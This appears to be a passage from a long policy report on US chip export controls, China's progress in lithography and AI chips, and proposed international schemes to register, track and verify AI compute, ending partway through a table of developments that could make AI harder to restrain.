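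Chinese developers' releases are consistent with this. Between late July and late October 2026, they mostly released small, cheap models rather than flagships, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). A chip shortage could explain this, but so could American companies having just made it harder to train on their models' output.

### Why is the gap between models so small?

China's best models are much closer to America's than its share of compute would suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long models with downloadable weights took to match the scores of the best closed models. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

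A simple model shows how surprising this is. The compute behind leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a developer's effective compute grows 15-fold. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's compute and both grow at this rate. Its lag should be

ln(10) ÷ ln(15) = 0.85 years

or about ten months. With tenfold algorithmic progress it would be seven months. A lag of 93 days would fit a rival with only twice as much compute.

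The choice of tests is part of the explanation. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. This suggests that public scores understate how far open models lag, and the private result is close to what the compute gap predicts. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months during 2026 on its own index. A group of US senators cited estimates of six to nine months for China's most advanced AI.

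Followers can also copy published methods, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of relying on distillation from stronger models. Moonshot says its previous Kimi model, K3, improved mainly because of a new in-house design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation, so copying can't fully explain Moonshot's progress.

Some of the Chinese models' compute may also have come from restricted chips. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents indicate Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are right, Kimi's success is partly due to gaps in the controls, and is weaker evidence of how well a Chinese developer could do without American chips.

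A three-month gap is still not good evidence that restricting chips doesn't work. Judging the controls requires knowing how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. They might have been level with American companies or ahead of them. Amazon can buy any chip it can afford, yet its open model Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. Talent, methods and a company's priorities clearly matter too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of chip access alone.

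The gap between the best models also doesn't show how much each country can use them. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times the chips, that country could answer ten times as many questions or run that many more AI agents on research or cyberattacks. Restrictions also take time to work, because chips companies bought before a ban keep running for years. Tao cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027 as access to Nvidia chips tightens. If it does, the efforts against distillation will be part of the reason, but it will be hard to tell how much they contributed.

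### The case for the controls

Supporters of export controls want the United States to have much more compute than China because compute has military uses as well as commercial ones. BIS lists weapons development and cyber-espionage among the dangers of letting Chinese companies rent large clusters. In this view, the controls can work even if some chips are smuggled. A buyer who pays double for smuggled chips gets half as much computing for the same money, and often has to combine orders of a few hundred chips each.

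Older chips can still pose a risk, according to the Institute for Progress. When Washington was considering H200 sales to China in December 2025, the institute pointed out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. China can't easily replace Nvidia's chips with its own, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

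Supporters answer the evidence of smuggling by calling for better enforcement. In many known cases, an obscure company ordered far more chips than it appeared to need. A regulator could catch some of these cases by comparing orders with the buyer's data center space and electricity supply, as Grunewald did for Thailand. The United States also left Southeast Asia without a general license requirement for years, so the leaks partly result from controlling one country but not its neighbors. It is too early to know whether the November rule will do better.

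### The case against them

The American chip industry's main objection to export controls is that lost sales mean less money for research. China accounted for 35 percent of American chip sales in 2022, according to comments the trade group SIA (2024) sent to BIS. SIA's members want to sell to China, but their argument is sound when a factory has spare capacity, because each extra sale helps pay for the next generation of chips. The argument is weaker for AI chips in 2026 because memory is so scarce that a chip Nvidia can't sell in China usually has another buyer. An extra chip for China can also mean one fewer for an American company.

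Critics also argue that the controls are creating the competitors they were supposed to hold back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Nvidia had 66 percent of China's market for AI GPUs in 2024, and Bernstein analysts thought its share could fall to about 8 percent in the coming years. Another analyst told Global Times that Chinese chips can already handle many of the jobs for which companies wanted Nvidia's H200s. Once developers rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, they have less reason to return to Nvidia, and Washington can no longer cut them off.

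That would be a serious drawback, but selling China more chips might not prevent it. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20 after the United States allowed them again, and it has pushed companies to buy domestic chips whether or not American ones were available. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway.

The controls also hurt other governments and companies. A data center in Malaysia can lose its main customers because of a U.S. decision, and the rules change so often that they are hard to plan around. In 2025 alone, the United States announced a worldwide licensing system, blocked the H20, abandoned the licensing system, allowed the H20 again and agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures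 over the November rule. China's control over refined minerals makes the threat somewhat credible.

Both sides agree that the controls give China a reason to build its own supply chain, but they disagree about how soon it could succeed. If Chinese factories need another decade to match Nvidia's output, the United States will have far more compute than China for a long time, which may justify the lost sales. If they need only a few years, the United States will have given up its largest foreign market for a short lead.

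## Will advanced chipmaking stay in a few hands?

Advanced chipmaking will probably stay in a few hands into the 2030s. China is the only serious outside challenger, and it is years away from producing its own EUV machines in volume. Subsidies in the United States, Japan and Europe are spreading factories across more countries, but most of the new factories belong to companies that already dominate the industry.

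### Controls on the machines

In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and export controls have kept such machines out of the country since, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. In October 2022 the United States also restricted exports of American etching, deposition and inspection tools to China, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023.

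Chinese fabs could still buy many deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, older lithography tools that use longer-wavelength light. They imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024. The most useful are immersion machines, which sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The Dutch government has since blocked exports of many advanced models, but it still lets some Chinese fabs buy a model that can make 7-nanometer chips.

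The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close that route. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they refused, the US could impose the limits itself, including on spare parts and repairs for machines already in China, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The repair ban could have an effect first, as installed machines wear out.

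Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). ASML argues that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking. It also has up to $9 billion of sales at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), so it would have reason to oppose the bill even if that argument were wrong.

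### Printing fine lines without EUV

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the width of the cone of light the optics can focus, and k is about 0.3 for a demanding process. Immersion DUV has a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35, which gives lines about 43 nanometers wide. EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and an aperture of 0.33, which gives lines about 12 nanometers wide.

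A fab without EUV can make finer lines through multi-patterning. It prints a coarse line, coats the edges with a thin film, and removes the original line, leaving the two strips of film as a finer stencil for the next etch. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, does this twice on its densest metal layers, according to the technology site KOCPC. That turns each printed line into four and reduces 43 nanometers to about 11, which is about as fine as EUV manages in a single exposure.

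The extra steps take machine time, and each can ruin chips. If a process needs 30 extra steps and each spoils 1 percent of the chips, the fab loses 26 percent of its output, or 60 percent if each step spoils 3 percent. The patterns also have to line up almost perfectly. Tom's Hardware warns that yields in a chip's metal wiring can collapse once alignment errors pass a certain limit.

SMIC has still made progress this way. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3, SMIC's newest process, and found that its logic was about as dense as that of TSMC's N6, a 2020 process that uses EUV for some layers. N+3 costs more and is less mature than N6. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found that N+3 was considerably less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometer processes.

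Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. It expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20 percent, and TSMC's chips to remain roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

### How many AI chips can China make?

Tao reports that SMIC's total capacity was about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in September 2026, equal to about 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. But SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for only 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or better in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Most of SMIC's growth is therefore in chips too old for leading AI hardware.

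Analysts disagree about whether those wafers are the main limit on Chinese AI chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) treats SMIC's capacity as a more immediate problem than chip design. Huawei reportedly gets 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity and its rival Cambricon 11 percent (钛媒体, *华为43%，寒武11%*). Epoch AI instead thinks high-bandwidth memory is Huawei's tightest limit.

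Wafer supply is probably not Huawei's main problem, as Epoch AI argues. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, each with two processors of 400 to 665 square millimeters. Even if only 30 percent of the processors worked, making them would take about 7,000 wafers a month, an eighth of SMIC's advanced capacity. Huawei's allocation is larger than that, presumably because it also covers phone processors. Wafers could still be the main problem for smaller companies that compete for the remaining capacity.

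Those 1.5 million chips have the combined speed of about 880,000 H100s, compared with about 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. If so, Chinese companies together make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is under 5 percent of Nvidia's output and a smaller share of the world's.

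These are peak speeds, and Huawei's software makes them harder to reach. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

### Memory after the stockpile runs out

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, just before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips this year use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

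CXMT, China's main memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But Nvidia's suppliers are expanding too, and Nvidia gets more computing out of each gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI's scenarios show how far Huawei could remain behind Nvidia.

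| Scenario | Huawei's yearly output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 880,000 | 4% |
| 2028, only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled as domestic memory | About 11 million | 11% |
| 2030, very fast expansion of Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

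The figure in the second row may be too low, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which Huawei could keep making. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has also moved its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. But even if Huawei made five times as much as that row shows, it would produce only about a twentieth of Nvidia's total.

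China is still closing the gap fastest in memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Huawei's weaker processors will hold it back more, and improving them much further depends on lithography.

### From a prototype to a production machine

China has an EUV prototype that fills nearly a whole factory floor. A Reuters investigation found that engineers completed the machine in early 2025 and that it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The prototype includes parts from old ASML machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the project's target for working chips is 2028, though people familiar with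 it think 2030 is more realistic.

A working chip would still be a long way from volume production, which needs machines that run reliably all day and print enough good wafers to pay for themselves. ASML took 13 years to go from its first EUV prototypes to volume production.

In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source that is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML needed about 250 watts for volume production. If each wafer needs the same amount of light, a 15-watt machine would print about 6 percent as many wafers an hour as a 250-watt machine.

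Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China's announcements about EUV may be partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn recalled earlier excitement over a Chinese DUV machine, but had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

China has since begun producing immersion DUV machines, though only for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). TrendForce cites a plan to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while James puts ASML's annual output at 130.

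Twenty-five machines would matter more than that comparison suggests. If each advanced wafer needs 40 immersion exposures and a machine takes 30 seconds for each, SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month would keep 28 machines busy. But the Chinese machine that SMIC was testing in 2025 was for 28-nanometer chips, so the first Chinese machines probably can't replace ASML's in the most demanding steps.

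The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated when Chinese machines could make advanced chips in volume by assuming that China would take as long as ASML and its customers did. One method counts from the start of development. The industry took 23 years to go from a research consortium in 1997 to 5-nanometer chips made with EUV in 2020. China made EUV a national goal in 2015, so the same pace would put China there in 2038. The other method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML model and adds the years ASML needed from there.

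| Milestone | Dated from the start of development | Dated from the current machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV machines making 7-nanometer chips in volume | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Chinese EUV machines making 5-nanometer chips in volume | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The investment bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV and expects high-volume production of immersion machines within two to five years, but it also thinks Chinese EUV is unlikely within a decade.

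The EUV dates are based on a single example, ASML, so they are only a starting point. China could be faster because it knows which approach worked and has hired former ASML employees. For example, it can skip xenon, which ASML tried in its light source before settling on tin. But China could also be slower, because ASML relied on about 5,100 suppliers, including some that already led the world in optics and lasers, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects.

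AI is the biggest reason to doubt a forecast based on ASML's pace. It can already help write the millions of lines of code that EUV machines need, and better simulations or automated laboratories could reduce the number of slow physical experiments. The late 2030s is a reasonable central guess if engineering continues at roughly its historical speed, but AI may speed it up.

### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

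ASML's argument that a blockade would backfire depends on what China would have done otherwise. The Chinese government was paying to develop lithography machines long before 2022. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002 to build DUV machines, was part of a state research program from the start. A second national program followed in 2008, and the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 made Chinese EUV a goal four years before the Netherlands blocked the first sale.

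The government couldn't easily buy customers for SMEE's machines. SMEE built a prototype of a 90-nanometer machine in 2011 but has sold almost none of these machines. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker "has ever dared to activate such a machine". Any fab that could get ASML's machines would have lost money by using SMEE's, so SMEE got little of the factory experience it needed to improve.

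Export controls gave Chinese toolmakers more customers. The memory maker YMTC bought roughly half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving toward fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce. Huawei began backing Chinese toolmakers after losing access to TSMC in 2020. SMIC also gained from less foreign competition for Chinese AI chips. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company raised prices.

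Chinese fabs still import photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, from Japan. Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the domestic market for the kinds used in DUV. A rough comparison with etching and deposition tools suggests that losing foreign suppliers helped Chinese producers more than subsidies alone did, though photoresist may also be harder to copy.

The export controls probably sped up Chinese toolmaking, but they also reduced how many advanced chips China can make today. Without them, SMIC would probably have bought EUV machines in 2019 and could now be making 5-nanometer chips or better in volume. China would then have far more AI compute but would depend on ASML for it, so Washington and The Hague could still have cut off its supply later. With the controls, the two governments used some of that leverage early to slow China during the 2020s.

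Chinese fabs are not short of money. Goldman Sachs expects them to spend about $44 billion on equipment in 2026, more than a quarter of the $165.9 billion that the industry association SEMI (2026) forecasts worldwide. SEMI's total also includes testing and packaging tools.

*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that observers quoted in Global Times think the shift to domestic suppliers is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. Global Times is a state newspaper with reason to print that view, but the view is plausible because a fab that has lost its supplier once will want a second source. If the observers are right, relaxing the controls now would give China more chips without making it as dependent on foreign suppliers as before. Tightening them would also speed up Chinese toolmaking less than ASML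 suggests, because much of that work is already under way.

### New fabs in allied countries

Subsidies elsewhere are changing where chips are made more than who makes them. In late 2024 the US government finalized about $19 billion in grants to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the three companies that already had processes at or near the leading edge. That was roughly half the money the CHIPS Act provided for manufacturing incentives.

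Japan and Europe have also subsidized new fabs. TSMC owns most of one in Kumamoto, Japan, which opened in 2024, and 70 percent of another in Dresden, Germany, with local companies holding the rest. Both projects started with older kinds of chips for cars and industry. Subsidies don't always work. Germany offered Intel about €10 billion for a leading-edge fab in Magdeburg, but Intel dropped the project in 2025.

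The main exception is Rapidus, a company founded in Japan in 2022 with heavy government backing. It is using technology from IBM and aims to start volume production of 2-nanometer chips in 2027. To succeed, it will also need enough orders to fill its fab, and most of the companies that left the leading edge did so because they couldn't get enough. If it succeeds, it will become the fourth leading-edge chipmaker, but it will still buy its EUV machines from ASML and be subject to the government of Japan, a US ally.

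Suppose TSMC makes 90 percent of some kind of chip, all of it in Taiwan, and then moves a third of that work to Arizona. Its contribution to the concentration index stays at 8,100 if the index is calculated by company, but falls to 4,500 if it is calculated by country. The move would reduce the damage from an earthquake or a blockade and give the US government direct authority over some of the fabs. A regulator who wanted to count or limit the chips would still deal with one manufacturer, but would need two governments to cooperate.

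### New methods and AI-assisted design

A new way of making chips could break this pattern, but some inventions would strengthen today's leading companies. The American start-up xLight wants to use a particle accelerator to produce EUV light for ASML's machines, so its success would help ASML. Substrate, by contrast, is developing X-ray lithography to replace those machines.

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on another accelerator-based source, called steady-state microbunching, and have reportedly received money for a test site. The technique could give China an EUV source that doesn't copy ASML's. But a light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and the AI Futures Project advises heavy skepticism about all of these efforts.

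Huawei is trying to avoid the problem by stacking transistors instead of shrinking them. Its LogicFolding method joins two or more layers of circuits into one chip, and China can still legally import most of the machines needed to join them. Huawei started with phone processors in 2026 and plans to use the method in AI chips from 2030.

Stacking is harder for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone processors work, but with the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter AI processors would. If Huawei joined two untested layers, both would work in 49 percent of the phone chips but only about 1 percent of the AI chips. Testing the layers first would avoid some of that loss, but joining them can also fail, and AI chips produce far more heat. Nvidia also plans to stack its chips, two years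 before Huawei and with much smaller transistors.

AI may make chips easier to design. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange the components of several generations of its TPUs. Cheaper design would let more companies challenge Nvidia, and AI could also weaken the three companies that dominate design software. But the additional designers would still depend on the same fabs. China already has 15 AI chip companies competing for SMIC's advanced wafers, so better design tools alone would give them more designs without adding capacity to manufacture them.

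### Is chip policy too slow to matter?

Some people argue that policies that move chip production will matter little for advanced AI, whether it develops quickly or slowly. A leading-edge fab takes four to five years to build, so if transformative AI arrives before 2030, its chips will come mostly from fabs that already exist or are nearly finished. If AI develops slowly, they argue, a country's gains will depend more on how widely it uses AI than on who makes the chips, and the chips will tend to go to whoever pays most.

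Critics replied that this leaves out the years in between and lumps together policies that work at different speeds. Controls on finished chips can affect AI within one to two years, because companies need 6 to 12 months to install chips and another 6 to 18 to train a model on them. Equipment controls take longer, but the 2019 block on EUV was limiting SMIC by about 2023. The critics also argued that chips differ from a commodity like oil because few companies can make them and an AI company that rents chips can lose access to them.

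One proponent of the original argument then conceded that export controls probably do matter. The proponent also accepted that where chips are made matters more than the argument's supporters had assumed, because a buyer can't easily check a finished chip for hidden backdoors. The proponent still doubted that policies to build more fabs would matter, and pointed out that equipment controls that start to affect AI around 2030 are too late for anyone who expects the decisive years to come before then.

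That reply is a strong argument against subsidizing fabs that nobody has started building. If a ban on selling lithography machines began in 2027, it might not affect AI models until the early 2030s, though a ban on repairing them could have an effect sooner. But the long delays also help keep chipmaking concentrated, since no rival can build a second TSMC by 2030.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, worries that chipmaking will spread before governments can use its concentration to govern AI. Ansari cites estimates that chips able to measure and report their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the work began in 2027, such chips would be common between 2032 and 2035. That is before the AI Futures Project expects Chinese EUV machines to make chips in volume, but within the range of dates it gives for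 Chinese DUV machines.

How long chipmaking will stay concentrated enough depends on the policy goal. American companies could keep a large lead in compute for another decade, because China would need EUV or an equally good substitute to match their supply. A worldwide limit on dangerous training runs is harder to maintain, because a second supplier could undermine it with far fewer chips. At 30 percent of their peak speed, the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 could together repeat Grok 4's training run in about three weeks, so such a limit would already need China's cooperation.

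## What would a deliberate scheme to track or cap chips require?

A worldwide limit on AI training would require the United States and China to know where almost all AI chips are and to check what large groups of them compute. Governments could begin tracking chips with the records and inspections they already use in other industries. Checking the computations is harder, because nobody has yet built monitoring equipment that two hostile governments would both trust.

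### Two proposals

Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty text in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would keep the records and organize inspections.

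| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping a cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared, inspected site |

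Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times the limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an undeclared cluster of that size would be too slow for a banned training run. But if 100 such clusters could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10²⁴ in a week, using about $50 million worth of chips. The draft therefore treats clusters as one if their owners have networked them to work together.

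The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a different scheme, Plan A. It is a recommendation written as a story, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* appeared on July 9, 2026, and the group was still revising it in September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would locate their chips, move them to data centers that each can inspect, and agree on a ceiling for AI capability that rises at the same rate for both. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI systems about as able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on making more powerful AI safe. Unlike the draft agreement, which would stop most progress toward more capable AI, Plan A would control the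 pace of that progress.

### Registering factories and recording sales

Both schemes start at the factories. Plan A would have chipmakers register with the government, admit inspectors and sell only to licensed customers. Under the draft agreement, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could usually buy chips from one another, but a sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, to keep a country from joining, building factories and then leaving.

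The council could also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. The cap would allow enough to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not enough for a country to stockpile chips, quit the agreement and build superintelligence before others could react.

Governments could do most of this with existing tools. Scher and colleagues point out that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants run. Inspectors could recognize the chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Such inspections have a precedent in a 1987 missile treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants, weighed large vehicles as they left and x-rayed some of them. A chip's outside reveals much less than a missile's, so chip inspectors would have to go into the factory.

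Each country would then keep a register of its large clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update it every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed, so that nobody could write off working chips as scrap.

### Finding the chips already sold

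In an August 2026 analysis of how governments could lose control of AI hardware, Barnett judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Old chips may have passed through several owners in several countries.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world's stock. By that reasoning, a government should not ignore old chips just because new ones will soon outnumber them.

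The draft agreement would give members 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit and gather the chips at inspected sites. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. In the United States, the government might have to compensate these owners.

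Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their proposed limit is 16 chips, so enforcing it would depend more on sales records, police powers and informants than on satellites.

The AI Futures Project expects governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Alexander. China had roughly 1.35 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, not counting chips its companies rent abroad. If China hid 1.5 percent of these, the hidden chips would equal about 20,000 H100s. A training run on them could exceed the draft agreement's limit in two days, but repeating Grok 4's training run would take more than two and a half years.

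A secret stock of that size would defeat the draft agreement's ban, but Plan A accounts for it. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project with 1.5 percent of a country's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and wants to solve the main safety problems before then. The plan therefore depends heavily on the estimate that searchers would find 98.5 percent of the compute. If they found only 95 percent, the hidden stock would be more than three times as large.

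Smuggled chips alone made up about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they often lack the records investigators would use to trace them. The Chinese government could probably find most of the ones in China, but American officials would want proof that it had declared them all. Barnett adds that some governments might stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let foreigners into military data centers.

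Under the draft agreement, a country would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours of the council ordering an inspection. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Each country's intelligence agencies would still monitor the other country, and whistleblowers could get asylum, but neither is as good as a right to inspect suspicious sites.

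### Checking what the chips compute

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. Knowing where chips are is only part of that, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Ansari rated 20 proposed ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI hardware in April 2026. These are the ratings for monitoring:

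| Method | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready now | They miss chips that owners use themselves |
| Software that recognizes AI training from power and network use | Ready now if owners cooperate | Untested against systematic disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Needs engineering but no new science | Customers can split work among companies |
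| Power monitoring | Ready now for finding large sites | Weather simulations and other heavy computing can look similar |
| Meters built into the chips | Needs research | No working prototype |

Software that recognizes AI training has reached 95 percent accuracy in tests, but most of its alarms would be false in a data center where few jobs are training. Suppose 200 of 10,000 jobs are training, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag 190 of the training jobs and 490 of the others. A cooperative company could explain the false alarms, but a government hiding a forbidden run could dismiss the real alarm as another mistake.

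Meters on the chip would give more direct evidence, and engineers have proposed several designs. In one, thousands of tiny security circuits could each disable part of the chip once it had used up its allowance of computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but they would be spread across the chip, with no single casing to protect them. Another design seals the chip in a protective case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This is easier to protect, but a single flaw could defeat it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip.

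The cheapest option is to adapt counters that H100s already contain, but Nvidia designed those for debugging, not to resist a determined owner. Ansari suggests using the counters for domestic rules and the sealed design where governments need more assurance. Tampering wouldn't have to be impossible, as long as it left evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relies on this principle and has more than 23,000 seals in place.

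Scher and colleagues would start with existing chips rather than wait for new ones. Under their draft, inspectors would work at each site with cameras and power meters, and would rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also require slower connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster ones than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This would make the limit enforceable sooner, but some legitimate services would be lost.

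*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to reduce that cost without relying on chips that both sides trust. Devices on the network cables would record traffic in a form that the owner can't later alter. Inspectors would pick random parts of the record and rerun the computation on isolated computers. If 1 percent of the records came from forbidden work, checking 500 of them would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Inspectors would also have to be sure that the devices covered every connection, because the sample can only reveal what was recorded.

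Alexander estimates that Plan A's verification equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Ansari cites estimates that meters built into chips could take up to eight years to become widespread. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts even the shorter schedule. He notes that Plan A needs about 99 percent coverage, while its own assessment rates core verification work as not started or not on track.

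### Restricting research

Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit ineffective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run just under the draft agreement's limit would after five years match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today, about half as many as Grok 4 took. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that greatly reduces the computation needed to train general-purpose AI or that helps developers split training across unmonitored sites. They would also ban research on better AI chips and chipmaking methods, so their scheme would slow hardware progress as well as track hardware. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

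Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers. Governments could plausibly interview that many people and keep track of where they work. The main hardware companies employ about a million people, so Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring those companies rather than individual employees. They acknowledge that a small group working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

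American law has a precedent for controlling AI research, because it treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a publication that wanted to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. AI research would be harder to control because far more people already know how to do it.

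Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with the same amount of compute could build a comparable one. This would make it harder for one company to gain a large secret lead, but it would also help anyone with hidden chips use them more efficiently. The AI Futures Project accepts that risk because it wants the scheme to last only a decade or two, while Scher and colleagues want theirs to last as long as necessary.

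### How governments could lose the option

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make it harder or even impossible to restrain AI, and judges whether governments could reverse each one.

| Barnett's judgment | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods that need much less compute; a catastrophically dangerous model, even unreleased; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can survive without human help |
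| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of old chips or new production; training across scattered sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world |
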